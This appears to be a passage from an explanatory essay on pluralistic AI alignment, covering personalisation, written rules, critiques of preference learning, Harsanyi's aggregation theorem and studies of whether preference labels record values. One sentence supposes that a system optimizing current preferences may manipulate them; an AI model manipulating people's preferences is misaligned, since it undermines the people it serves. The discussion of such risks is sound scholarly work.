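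Personalisation protects such minorities better but reduces privacy. Developers can train the models using only anonymous identifiers, but the deployed system needs some information about each user. It may match people poorly if they are new, share an account or resemble none of the annotators. Separate models are also expensive, so a developer may build them only for the largest groups.

The main drawback of collecting different feedback is the time and money it takes, though whoever writes the new question also gains some influence over the answers. Written rules give the developer more influence than that, because the developer makes the decision instead of the annotators. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting what a system's rules restrict, who set the limits, and whether those limits suppress some populations more than others. It adds that when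 the stakes are high, the rules may need public participation or institutional approval, because good predictive performance alone can't justify them.

### The case against preferences as the target

Most of these options assume that people's preferences are the right thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, arguing that people form preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is at best indirect evidence of what matters. In one of their examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Even if every user answered and gave the same answer on a retest, the labels would measure only what users enjoy and leave out the writers' claims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

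Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that using a single score means assuming people can weigh all their values on one scale, which they often can't do in a hard moral or personal choice. Preferences also change, sometimes because people have adapted to bad circumstances, and a system that optimizes for current preferences may manipulate them. Replacing the single score with a distribution does not answer these objections, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly criticize distributional preference learning too.

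Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate. For example, a good general-purpose assistant would help someone make an informed choice between two careers without pretending to know which is better. Preference labels would still be useful as evidence of how well responses meet the standards. They think RLHF already works this way in practice, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

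Two later papers support part of this criticism. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly attributed the choice to agreement with the response's values, and this share did not rise steadily as the two responses' values grew further apart. People may leave some of their reasons unstated, but a developer can't assume that a preference label from such a conversation records a value.

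The classic defence of combining preferences is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the AI system and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

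Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real people don't meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, because some of their preferences are incomplete. They also argue that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification that the theorem can't provide. The copyright labels are even further from meeting those conditions, since the developer never asked the writers.

A more practical reply is that people disagree about principles as well as responses, so whoever sets the standards must either combine people's views or overrule some of them. Using standards doesn't avoid the measurement problems either. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind constitutional AI, which also depend on human judgements that may be unstable. If half of the people who approve a rule about "respecting autonomy" think it forbids unsolicited advice and the other half think it doesn't,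 the rule is as ambiguous as a question about "helpfulness".

This reply shows that written standards need an audit too, but it does not make the copyright labels suitable for training. The dispute also affects how a developer should respond to a high $\tau$. It is a reason to personalise if the labels are descriptive, which record what users want, but if they are prescriptive, which apply a shared standard, it suggests that the standard is unclear or misapplied. Personalising would then build that confusion into the model. Users' wishes are a sensible target for the length of a health explanation, but they can't determine whether two drugs interact or what a writer is owed.
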